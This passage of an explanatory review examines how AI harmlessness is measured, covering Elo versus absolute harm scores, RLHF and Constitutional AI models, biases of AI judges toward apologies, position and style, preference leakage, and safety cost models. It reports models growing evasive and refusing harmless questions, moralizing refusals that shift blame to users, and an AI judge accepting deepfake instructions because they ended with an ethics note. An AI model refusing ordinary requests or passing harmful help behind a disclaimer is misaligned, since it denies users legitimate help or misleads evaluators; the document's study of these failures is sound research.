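Late in training, the helpful-and-harmless RLHF model's harmlessness Elo fell, which suggested it was getting worse, but its absolute harmfulness also fell, which suggested it was getting better. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming increasingly evasive. Workers who compared responses had instructions to penalize evasiveness, but workers who rated attacks had no reason to, because a refusal means the attack failed. The helpful-only RLHF model got worse on both measures. Its Elo fell and its absolute harmfulness rose, probably because it was becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests.

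This disagreement between the Elo and absolute scores is better evidence about the instruction than the smaller gap between the RLHF models, because both scores track the same model through training, whereas the April and December gaps came from different models. It isn't conclusive, because the two scores used different groups of workers and different prompts. Workers wrote their own prompts for the Elo comparisons, while the absolute score used a fixed set, so a model could have improved on the fixed prompts and got worse on others.

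Ganguli and colleagues had already seen evasive models do well when workers rated their own attacks. The models most resistant to attack generated 16 responses each time, and workers saw only the two that a reward model scored as least harmful. The researchers noted that these models tended to be "harmless by being evasive".

### Three models ranked in opposite orders

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, found a complete reversal between the two scores. They trained three versions of a 175-billion-parameter model, using the same prompts and the same partly trained helpful model as a starting point. The first used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, as in Constitutional AI. The second replaced the harmlessness labels with AI labels based on a "good for humanity" constitution, under which the AI judges, for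 example, which response is "less risky for humanity in the long run". The third version's reward model was trained only on the good-for-humanity labels.

| Labels in the reward model | Harmlessness Elo after training | Absolute harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness, AI harmlessness | Highest | Most harmful |
| Human helpfulness, AI good-for-humanity | Nearly as high | In between |
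| AI good-for-humanity only | Lowest | Least harmful |

After 250 of its 500 training steps, the model trained only on AI labels had about the same harmlessness Elo score as the version based on Constitutional AI. It then fell behind as it became more evasive. For example, when the researchers asked whether it had a right to self-identity, it replied that it was not designed to have opinions and recommended consulting human experts. The crowdworkers in this study also had instructions to penalize evasiveness when both responses were harmless.

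Kundu and colleagues conclude that the two scores capture "distinct notions of harmfulness" and need not rise and fall together. Their result also shows that AI feedback can produce evasive models. They think the main cause of the evasiveness was the lack of helpfulness labels, since the good-for-humanity model with these labels did not become evasive.

### Whether to penalize evasion

Evasive answers have drawbacks. When Bai and colleagues asked their helpful-and-harmless RLHF model about the best career path for a woman, it said it was unable to respond. The question is harmless, and a reader learns nothing from the refusal, not even what the objection was. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found refusals in 6.4 percent of translations and 7.2 percent of summaries, in a setting where the material is often disturbing but still has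 to be translated and summarized. Some refusals may even cause harm, such as a canned reply to someone who describes being abused, and there is a case for counting those in a harmlessness score.

A harmlessness score that penalizes evasion no longer measures harmlessness alone. A developer worried about help with weapons may accept a few more canned refusals in exchange for fewer harmful answers, but a combined score doesn't show which of the two has changed. Rewarding explanations can also create problems. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which analyses 3,200 responses, found that most of the models it tested justify refusals on ethical grounds in a way that shifts blame onto the user. Constitutional AI models trained for too long could be overly harsh, or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

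Reporting refusals separately would avoid much of this. In the criminal-court study, three AI judges agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals, with a kappa of about 0.98. They agreed less on whether a response carried a disclaimer, with a kappa of about 0.75 to 0.80. They would probably also agree less on whether a refusal was evasive, because that depends on how well the response explains the refusal.

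### What the AI-feedback result shows

Bai and colleagues report that the Constitutional AI models were significantly more harmless than the RLHF models. Workers made these comparisons under the new instruction, but the human harmlessness labels were collected under the old one. The helpful-and-harmless RLHF models had learned from labels that probably rewarded evasive answers, and workers then marked the models down for giving them.

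The AI labels fitted the new test much better. Several of the labelling model's principles were instructions to avoid preachy or overly reactive responses. The Constitutional AI models had also trained on rewritten answers that were rarely evasive before reinforcement learning, while the RLHF models started directly from a base model. After comparing sample answers, the researchers described one of the Constitutional AI models as "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive" than the helpful-and-harmless RLHF models. Much of its Elo lead may therefore have come from being less evasive rather than less harmful.

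A fairer comparison would collect human labels under the new instruction and train both models from the same starting point. Without that comparison, the study can't show that a language model judges harm better than people do, but it does show a practical advantage of AI feedback. When Anthropic changed its view of a good refusal, it could get new AI labels by rewriting a few principles, whereas the April study had needed about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons from people.

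Lee and colleagues used Anthropic's public harmlessness labels in the PaLM 2 experiment, so their human-feedback model may also have learned to be evasive. But their raters judged each response alone, so there were no ties to break with a rule about evasiveness. Canned refusals should have helped the human-feedback model on that measure, yet it still scored lower than the AI-feedback model. A penalty for evasion therefore can't explain AI feedback's lead in PaLM 2, though it may explain much of the lead in Constitutional AI.

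## How wording and presentation sway judgements of harm

Anthropic told its crowdworkers which style of response to prefer. Judges also have preferences they weren't told to apply, such as favoring apologies or whichever response comes second, and these can determine the result of a harmlessness comparison.

Such preferences matter most when two responses are about equally harmful. Adding a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula shows why:

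P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + s)))

Here d measures how much less harmful A's response is than B's, and s measures how much more the judge likes A's style. Suppose s is 0.5. If the responses are equally harmful, d is 0, and the judge picks A 62 percent of the time instead of 50. If A's response is much less harmful, with d at 3, the same style preference raises A's chance only from 95 to 97 percent. Many harmlessness comparisons have a d close to 0, which is why a slight style preference could erase A's lead in the earlier example of forced choices.

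### The same response with an apology in front

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured these preferences in AI judges. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five language models wrote the responses, which formed 2,303 pairs, and two or three trained annotators labelled each pair. Eleven models from five families served as judges.

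In the tie-detection test, each judge compared a response with an altered copy of itself. For example, the researchers put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The tweets themselves were unchanged, so the two versions were equally harmful and the right verdict was a tie. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, then subtracted the original's share of wins from the altered copy's. A score of 100 means the altered copy always won, and 0 means the judge had no net preference.

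The win-rate-shift test was closer to a real evaluation. The judge compared responses from two models, then compared them again after the researchers had altered every response from one model. An ideal judge would produce the same win rate both times.

| Judge | Apology, tie detection | Apology, win-rate shift | Position, tie detection | Position, win-rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | +5 | −4 |
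| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | 0 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −11 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +9 | +18 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | +13 |

A positive number means the judge favoured the apology or the response shown first. Nine of the eleven judges favoured the apology by at least 39 points in the tie-detection test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suspect that these judges had learned to associate apologies with safety, because language models usually apologize when they refuse. Command R favoured responses without an apology, and apologies hardly affected the choices of the larger Command R Plus.

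GPT-4 Turbo's preference for the apology shrank from 97 points to 15 when the responses came from different models, as the formula predicts, since many of those pairs differed in harm. But 15 points is still large. If ties count as half a win, harmful rates would have to differ by 30 points to move a win rate that far, and the two PaLM 2 models differed by 12. The test exaggerates what happens in practice, because two trained models would rarely differ so completely in how often they apologize.

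Position had the opposite pattern. GPT-4o tended to choose the second response when the two differed but had no preference when they were identical, probably because it could detect that they were. Evaluators can correct for position bias by presenting the responses in both orders and averaging the results, as Lee and colleagues did when they collected AI labels, but there is no equally simple fix for a bias towards apologies.

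Other changes had less effect. Lengthening responses without changing their meaning moved no judge's win rate by more than about 2 points. In the tie-detection test, the judges that reacted most to length disliked the longer version. The human raters in the PaLM 2 experiment seemed to like longer summaries, but longer summaries usually contain more information, whereas the lengthened responses did not. A made-up source lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points, while a closing offer of further help moved it by at most 2.

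Random variation can't explain the effect of apologies. When the researchers repeated the same comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7 percent of its verdicts, the most of any judge, but these changes largely cancelled out. No judge's win rates moved by more than a percentage point.

### Why agreement with people doesn't rule this out

Researchers usually check an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. In *Safer or Luckier?*, agreement ranged from 62 to 71 percent across the eleven judges, and it varied more within some harm areas.

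| Harm area | Pairs | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 1,152 | 66% | 78% |
| Sexually explicit content | 484 | 47% | 73% |
| Toxicity | 428 | 64% | 70% |
| Misinformation | 131 | 50% | 61% |
| Self-harm | 108 | 47% | 59% |

Half the pairs concern child sexual abuse material, where agreement was highest, so the overall figures would be lower if each area counted equally. The self-harm figures have a margin of error of about 9 points.

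These agreement rates are all well below the more than 80 percent that *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported for general quality. Some of the shortfall may come from the instructions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant encouraged the human annotators to pick the better-quality response when both were equally safe, but told the AI judges to call a tie. A judge that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore have disagreed with the annotators on many of those pairs.

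Agreement with people is also a poor measure of whether style sways a judge. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement, at 62 percent, but apologies barely affected its judgements. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people more often, at 67 percent, but apologies swayed it nearly every time. If most of the safe responses in a dataset begin with "I'm sorry", a judge that only checks for those words will often agree with people.

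Panels of judges helped somewhat. The most robust panel took a majority vote of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers chose the last two partly because one favoured the second response about as strongly as the other favoured the first, and a vote can cancel opposite biases. The panel agreed with people 70 percent of the time, and style swayed it much less than it swayed most single judges. Apologies and position still had some effect, though. A vote can't cancel a bias that most of the judges share. The researchers also picked the panel after seeing how each judge did on these tests, so it may do worse on new data.

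### Style in general comparisons

Evidence from outside safety suggests that style strongly influences judges even when they also consider other qualities. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four AI judges to rate responses to general questions overall and separately on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models they compared, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.881 with correctness and 0.727 with safety.

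The safety figure calls for caution because most of the models got nearly the same safety score on these questions, which left safety little room to affect the outcome. A judge may also choose a response first and then set the style score to match. The researchers avoided both problems in a second experiment by altering one model's responses and measuring how far its score fell. A sarcastic but harmless rewrite cut the score by 96 percent, while making one important fact in each response wrong cut it by only 13 percent.

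Preference training can then raise a model's win rate much more than its safety. In one case that Feuer and colleagues tested, it raised the model's score from an AI judge from 4.3 to 12.4, but its average on safety benchmarks with fixed answers rose only from 50.6 to 51.0. With a different starting model, the judge's score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 and the safety average from 43.9 to 48.9. Some gains in win rate therefore come with real gains in safety, but the size of the gain in win rate is a poor guide to the size of the gain in safety.

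Style may influence judges more when they see two responses together. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) had AI judges either choose between two responses or score each one alone. The judges were less accurate when choosing between responses in 319 pairs where one response followed the user's instruction and the other only looked better. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 68 percent when choosing between responses and 78 percent when scoring them alone, although the difference was only 2 points for the stronger GPT-4o.

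The judges often noticed the flaw and chose the wrong response anyway. The researchers read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on pairs, and in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the worse response's flaw. Having GPT-4o-mini assess each response separately before choosing between them brought it back to 78 percent.

On ordinary pairs, four of the five judges did better when they compared the responses directly. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52 to 69 percent. Jeong and colleagues tested whether responses followed instructions, not whether they were harmful, so it isn't certain which result applies to harmlessness. Harmful text behind an apology looks a lot like one of the deceptive pairs, but two sensible refusals don't, and scoring them separately would often produce another tie.

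### Whether newer judges do better

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but for a different purpose, to see whether they would apply a definition of safety that differed from the one they had learned in training. The judges mainly classified users' requests as safe or unsafe, and similar tests on responses gave consistent results.

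Under one new definition, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive topic counted as unsafe, including a question about where to find help. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5 percent. Leaving out the standard definition made almost no difference to their accuracy.

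The judges seem to have understood the new definitions, because they adapted more than twice as well when the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety. Alloula and colleagues conclude that safety training had fixed what the judges treated as unsafe, and that written instructions could hardly change it. A developer who writes a detailed harm policy for an AI judge may therefore get verdicts based mostly on the policy of the company that trained the judge.

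The study didn't retest apologies, position or length, so it can't show whether newer judges are less easily swayed when they compare two responses. For single ratings, the evidence is more encouraging. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, found that changes of wording barely affected the ratings of most of the eight judges they tested, though a few had blind spots. They also found that telling a judge to grade only the content helped. An instruction to ignore tone may work better than a new definition of harm because it doesn't conflict with the judge's existing standard of what is unsafe.

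### How people and AI judges treat refusals

People and AI judges clearly differ on refusals that cite ethics. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge about 50,000 pairs that Chatbot Arena users had voted on. A classifier found 2,655 ethical refusals among the responses, defined as those that declined because of harm, legality or a similar concern. The last column counts each tie as half a win.

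| Judge | Refusal wins | Refusal loses | Tie | Half-credit win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 34.5% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when users were. But they lost equally often with both, so GPT-4o's extra wins correspond to ties among the users. If each tie counts as half a win, the gap in win rates falls from 23 percentage points to 12.

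GPT-4o's leniency seems specific to refusals on ethical grounds. Technical refusals, such as "I don't have access to real-time data", had almost the same half-credit win rate with users (35.5 percent) as with GPT-4o (34 percent), even though GPT-4o called fewer ties on every kind of response. Its reluctance to call ties therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap on ethical refusals. The leniency also remained when Pasch adjusted for the response's length and similarity to the prompt. After that adjustment, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points with users, 23 with Llama 3 and 12 with GPT-4o.

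None of this shows that the AI judges were wrong, because Arena asks which response is better, not which is less harmful. A user who wanted an answer can vote against a refusal without thinking it did any harm. Other evidence suggests that users' dislike of refusals is genuine. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared conversations in which the same model refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one. For about half the models with precise enough data, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The rest showed no clear effect.

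People also judge ethics partly by how a chatbot responds. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the type of response accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04 percent. People reacted worst to direct refusals and most mildly to partial help. The responses differed in how much they helped as well as in tone, so the 22 percent doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

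Replacing human evaluators with an AI judge will probably shift results towards whichever model refuses more on ethical grounds, which is not necessarily the one trained on AI feedback. In the Constitutional AI study, the models trained on human harmlessness labels were the evasive ones, and a judge like GPT-4o might have rated them higher than Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

### When the judge and the feedback source share a taste

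An AI judge may favour a model trained on the judge's preferences, even if that model is no safer than a rival trained on human feedback. If the judge favours apologetic responses, for example, the model will have learned to apologize more and will win close comparisons for doing so.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of advantage in *Preference Leakage*. They trained each copy of a small model on responses from one of three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the teachers judge the copies against one another. For each copy in a pair, they averaged its win rates under its own teacher and the other copy's teacher, then calculated the percentage by which its win rate under its own teacher exceeded that average. The pair's score is the average of the two copies' results. If each copy wins 60 percent of the time under its own teacher and 40 percent under the other,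 its average is 50 percent and the pair's score is 20 percent, because 60 is 20 percent more than 50.

For copies of Mistral-7B taught by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the score was 23.6 percent. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero. The teachers couldn't reliably recognize their own copies' responses, but a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three copies apart 82 percent of the time. The copies had thus picked up some recognizable habits, and a judge can apparently favor such habits without identifying their source.

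These copies learned by imitating whole responses, whereas a model trained with RLAIF learns from an AI's choices between responses. Li and colleagues also tested learning from choices, by training directly on preference labels without a separate reward model, and the score fell to 5.2 percent. A copy would get that score if its win rate was 52.6 percent when judged by its own teacher and 47.4 percent when judged by the other. This is the closest available estimate for AI feedback, and although small, it would matter in a comparison where the overall result is near 50 percent.

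The test used general questions, and both models in each comparison had learned from an AI. Extending its result to harmlessness comparisons against a model trained on human feedback is therefore an inference. The effect could be larger there, because many pairs of responses differ little in harm and because Li and colleagues found more favouritism on subjective questions than on mathematics. It could also be smaller, if both models refuse dangerous requests in similar words.

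Using a judge from another company, as Xu and colleagues did, reduces the problem but does not remove it. Li and colleagues' score can only detect preferences on which two judges differ. If both favour apologies equally, both favour the apologetic model, and the score is zero. In *Safer or Luckier?*, all nine judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral favoured apologies, and only Cohere's two Command R models did not. Switching between the first four companies would not have removed this preference.

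Human judges may likewise share tastes with human labellers, which would favour the model trained on human feedback. The raters in the PaLM 2 experiment were people, so any such advantage should have gone to that model. The RLHF model still had the higher harmful rate, so shared taste is unlikely to explain AI feedback's lead there.

### Controlling for style

Evaluators can try to remove the effect of style after judging. One way is to fit the formula at the start of this section using measured features, such as the difference in length, in place of s. The fitted model then estimates what the win rate would be if both responses had the same features. AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark, corrects for length, but this kind of correction only accounts for the features measured. Li and colleagues still found a leakage score of 18.4 percent on that benchmark for the Mistral copies taught by GPT-4o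 and Gemini 1.5.

Another way is to rewrite the responses in a neutral style before the judge sees them. When Li and colleagues did this, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. In a separate test, they compared AI verdicts with human ones to measure how much more often a judge erred in favour of a related model than against it. Paraphrasing the responses didn't reduce this bias, which went from 17.8 to 18.7, and neither did a prompt meant to counter it. Adjusting the judge's verdicts using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

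All these controls require separating style from substance, which is hard to do for harmlessness. A warning not to mix bleach with ammonia can prevent an injury, so including it makes a response safer. But a paragraph on ethics at the end of a guide to fraud doesn't make the guide any less useful for committing fraud. A control that treats all cautionary language as style would remove the credit for both.

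AI judges can make the opposite mistake and accept a harmful response because of how it is presented. In tests described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a model prompted in Telugu gave step-by-step instructions for a deepfake advertising campaign that used a brand's spokesperson without permission. The AI judge accepted the response because it ended with a short section on ethics.

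Clearer instructions can settle some of these cases. Under the rubric in *AfriGuard* (2026), a response is harmful if it gives meaningful help with harm, even if it also contains a disclaimer or a partial refusal. The judging prompt in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) has separate questions for whether a response was safe and whether it gave enough warnings, so a judge can credit a good warning without rating the rest of the response as safe.

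Statistical controls can also mislead when style and safety occur together. Suppose model A refuses dangerous requests and always apologizes, while model B answers them and never apologizes. The apology then predicts all of A's wins, so correcting for apologies could remove a real difference in safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant avoided this problem by adding the same apology to responses without otherwise changing them. Evaluators can do the same with a sample of the responses they are comparing and report how much the win rate changes.

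## Why a win rate cannot say whether either model is safe

Even if evaluators removed every bias towards style, a win rate would still show only which of two models is safer. Both models could be safe enough to release, or both could be dangerous. Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings have the same limit because they are calculated only from pairwise comparisons.

### Ratings without a zero point

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so any constant c added to both cancels out:

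P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp((r_B + c) − (r_A + c))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

More votes give a more precise estimate of the gap, but no number of votes can show where on the scale either model belongs.

Whoever fits a Bradley-Terry model has to choose where zero falls on the rating scale. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes two common choices, fixing one competitor's rating or making all the ratings add up to zero. It recommends the second because that choice gives the smallest total variance in the estimates, which is a good statistical reason but has nothing to do with safety.

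In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) had people compare their model with three others on 1,172 prompts, and gave each opponent a rating of 1,200. Their model's harmlessness rating was 1,267 against the first opponent, 1,213 against the second and 1,209 against the third. The rating changed with the opponent even though the model stayed the same, and none of the three ratings shows how often the model did harm.

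Reward models have the same problem in a stronger form. They are trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so even adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave every predicted preference unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

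The missing zero matters in practice because very different harmful rates can produce the same win rate. In both pairs of models below, A and B fail on different prompts, and the judge prefers the harmless response whenever only one is harmful:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| A's harmful rate | 1% | 20% |
| B's harmful rate | 3% | 60% |
| Ties | 96% | 20% |
| A's decisive win rate | 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% | 60 / (60 + 20) = 75% |
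| A's Elo lead, ties dropped | 191 | 191 |

A reader who saw only the 75 percent win rate, or only the 191-point Elo gap, couldn't tell whether the better model fails once in a hundred prompts or once in five. Counting each tie as half a win would separate these two pairs, at 51 and 70 percent, but models with harmful rates of 41 and 43 percent would also produce 51.

A full count of wins, losses and ties narrows the range of possible harmful rates. If the judge goes purely by yes-or-no harm labels, A's harmful rate is at least the share of prompts it lost and at most that share plus all the ties, since every tie could be a pair of harmful responses. That puts A's rate between 20 and 40 percent in the second pair, but between 1 and 97 percent in the first. More ties mean a wider range for both models. Even the lower limit fails if the judge also marks responses down for style or evasiveness.

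A comparison does reveal a model's harmful rate when the opponent's responses are known to be harmless. Suppose the opponent always gives the same polite refusal, and the judge considers only harm. The model then loses when its response is harmful and ties when it isn't, so its share of losses is its harmful rate. But the evaluator had to decide in advance that the refusal was harmless, and the judge is effectively giving each response an absolute rating of harmful or harmless.

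### More wins, fewer satisfactory answers

Win rates and absolute ratings can also move in opposite directions. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (2024) collected both for the same responses. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on preference labels from ChatGPT and compared it with the same model before that training. The test had 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories, including mathematics, summaries and safety.

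Evaluators didn't know which model had written which response. They chose a winner or called a tie, and also marked each response as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A satisfactory response had to be honest, harmless and helpful.

| Model | Win rate over starting model | Satisfactory responses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 62.92% |
| ChatGPT labels, early in training | 51.45% | 62.50% |
| ChatGPT labels, middle of training | 58.13% | 58.33% |
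| ChatGPT labels, late in training | 54.37% | 54.58% |
| Improved AI labels (HRLAIF) | 56.87% | 65.00% |

By the middle of training, evaluators clearly preferred the new model, but the share of satisfactory responses had fallen by 4.58 percentage points, or only 11 responses out of 240. Chance could account for much of that drop, but the decline was probably real because the model's average on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps.

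Li and colleagues credit the wins mainly to style. The trained model gave longer and more detailed versions of answers that were already satisfactory. For example, when asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15 percent tip, both models correctly answered $28.75, but the trained model won because it also explained the calculation. On open-ended questions, it won 85 percent of the comparisons even though the share of satisfactory answers stayed at 95 percent.

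Mistakes accounted for most of the unsatisfactory answers. When the trained model was asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, it added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately. ChatGPT's labels had done little to train it to be accurate. They matched human judgements on 58.6 percent of a sample of pairs, and on only 48.1 percent of pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions.

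In their improved method, the researchers had the labelling model check answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions against known solutions before comparing them. They also added training examples in which the model had rewritten its own harmful responses. The resulting model had a slightly lower win rate than the first method's model but gave 16 more satisfactory answers, so a developer choosing by win rate would have picked the worse model.

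The first method's losses were in correctness and truthfulness, so they are not evidence about harm. On the safety prompts, satisfactory responses rose from 90 to 95 percent, or one more response out of 20. A toxicity classifier flagged 0.76 percent of the model's responses after training, down from 1.84 percent. The study shows that a win rate can rise while an absolute measure falls, but it does not show that AI feedback makes a model more harmful. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) warns of a similar problem in medicine, where a clear and confident answer can win a comparison even though it is less accurate or less safe.

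### Adding a safe-or-unsafe label

Comparison data can show whether a response is safe if people also judge each response alone. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of this kind in *BeaverTails*. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, then ranked the responses to the same prompt by harmlessness. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. Every safe response had to rank above every unsafe one.

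Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, a companion project, used labels and rankings together to train a cost model. This network gives each response a cost, C, which should be higher for more harmful responses, above zero for unsafe ones and below zero for safe ones. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

Loss = −log σ(C_more − C_less) − log σ(s_more × C_more) − log σ(s_less × C_less)

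C_more is the cost of the response that annotators ranked more harmful, and C_less is the cost of the other. The label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula. The penalty −log σ(z) is close to zero when z is large and positive, and grows as z becomes more negative.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry comparison. It is small when the more harmful response has a much higher cost, and adding a constant to both costs doesn't change it. The second and third terms apply the safety labels. Each is small when an unsafe response has a cost well above zero or a safe response has a cost well below zero.

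Suppose an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of −2. The comparison term is about 0.02 and each label term about 0.13, for a total loss of 0.27. Adding 5 to both costs gives 7 and 3. The comparison term is still 0.02, but the safe response now has a positive cost, which classifies it as unsafe, and the total rises to about 3.07. With the comparison term alone, both sets of costs would have the same loss.

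Dai and colleagues explain the label terms with an imaginary response that has a cost of zero and lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Labeling a response with cost C unsafe means judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, which has probability σ(C − 0), and labeling it safe means judging it less harmful, which has probability σ(0 − C). The labels thus become ordinary Bradley-Terry comparisons, and nobody has to write the imaginary response. It anchors the scale much as the polite refusal did, except that it sits on the boundary instead of well inside the safe region.

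Safety labels also made the results easier to interpret. After three rounds of training, the model's harmlessness Elo score from human comparisons was 1,238, up from the 1,000 the researchers had assigned to the starting model. Over the same training, the share of its responses to the test prompts that were labeled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. Readers can judge whether that percentage is acceptable, which they can't do from the Elo score alone.

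The zero still depends on the people who wrote the 14 categories, and stricter guidelines would move it. Dai and colleagues limited only the average cost, with an adjustable margin, because requiring every possible response to have a cost of zero or less was impractical. A model could therefore meet the safety target if many harmless responses offset a few clearly harmful ones.

### Whether comparisons can move the boundary

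Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparison term can push a harmless response's cost above zero, the threshold for harmful. When annotators rank one of two harmless responses as more harmful, the loss falls if the cost model moves the two costs further apart. The harmlessness labels should keep both costs below zero, but there can be more comparisons than labels. For example, five responses to one prompt have five labels but form ten pairs.

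In the worked example, the safer of two harmless responses has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the comparisons between the two have twice the weight of the labels. The other response then settles at a cost of about 0.1, which puts it on the unsafe side.

That weighting doesn't match the formula above, which includes both responses' labels every time it uses a pair. Each comparison that pushes the second response's cost up therefore comes with a label term that pushes it down. The two balance at half the first response's cost, or −0.45, which is still safe. However, Ji and colleagues write the loss with the labels averaged over responses and the comparisons averaged over pairs. A response that annotators rank as more harmful in every pair then has twice as much weight on its comparisons, and its cost could end up near 0.1, as Pandit and colleagues calculate. The problem therefore depends on how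 developers weight the two kinds of data, though the comparison pushes the two costs apart under either weighting.

Pandit and colleagues also tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 responses. It rated only 94 as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. One response it rated unsafe called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it. The researchers think the cost model also reacts to alarming words, so the test can't show how many of the errors came from comparisons. It does show that a cost model's zero can be badly wrong on new prompts, so anyone who wants to use it as a safety threshold first needs to check it against fresh human labels.

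Pandit and colleagues' solution is to train the cost model on safe-or-unsafe labels alone. That discards useful information, since the labels don't show which of two unsafe responses is worse. Ji and colleagues compared a model trained with their cost model to models trained with 14 harm classifiers, one for each category. GPT-4 judged the cost-model version more harmless than the starting model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent for the better of two classifier-based versions. The classifiers differed from the cost model in other ways too, so training on comparisons may not account for the whole gap.

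### What comparisons do better

Comparisons lose the zero point because they depend only on the difference between two scores, but this also protects them from one kind of error. A rater who scores everything one point higher than a colleague still picks the same winners, because the extra point cancels. This is an advantage when judging harmfulness, where raters may interpret a scale differently, as Bai and colleagues warned about their 0-to-4 score.

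AI judges can also apply a scale inconsistently. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that when judges scored texts one at a time, their scores shifted substantially with the language, while their accuracy at choosing the better of two responses stayed fairly stable. The accuracy of four AI judges on safety pairs changed by no more than 2.4 percentage points between English and Russian, although two of the four reward models in the same test lost 7 points. An evaluator who compared harmfulness scores across languages could easily mistake a shift in the judge's scoring for a change in the model's behavior.

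Comparing two responses can also be easier than scoring one. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still be confident that it is safer than another. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that experts judging paintings under matched conditions agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them one at a time. The difference was larger for qualities that the instructions defined less clearly.

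When judging harm, raters may agree more on labels than on comparisons, at least when they only have to say whether a response is safe. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.68 percent of the time but on harmlessness comparisons only 60.91 percent. Some of those comparisons were between two safe responses or two unsafe ones, so the label couldn't be used to rank them. A yes-or-no label is also easier to give than a score out of ten, so both results can be right.

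AI judges can also be more easily swayed by style when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), distracting features such as an assertive tone or needless length reversed about 35 percent of choices between two responses but only about 9 percent of the preferences implied by separate scores. A comparison cancels out a judge's overall leniency but not its bias toward one response's style.

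Comparisons can also hide rare but serious failures, which may be what a developer most needs to find when judging harmlessness. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5 percent of the outputs of text-generating models. Rankings based on the distance between each output and the correct text put most of the damaged models near the bottom, while rankings based on comparisons barely changed. A terrible output loses one comparison, just as a slightly worse one does. They therefore recommend using several measures, but still find comparisons useful for identifying promising models when quality is hard to define.

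### What the win-rate theorem assumes

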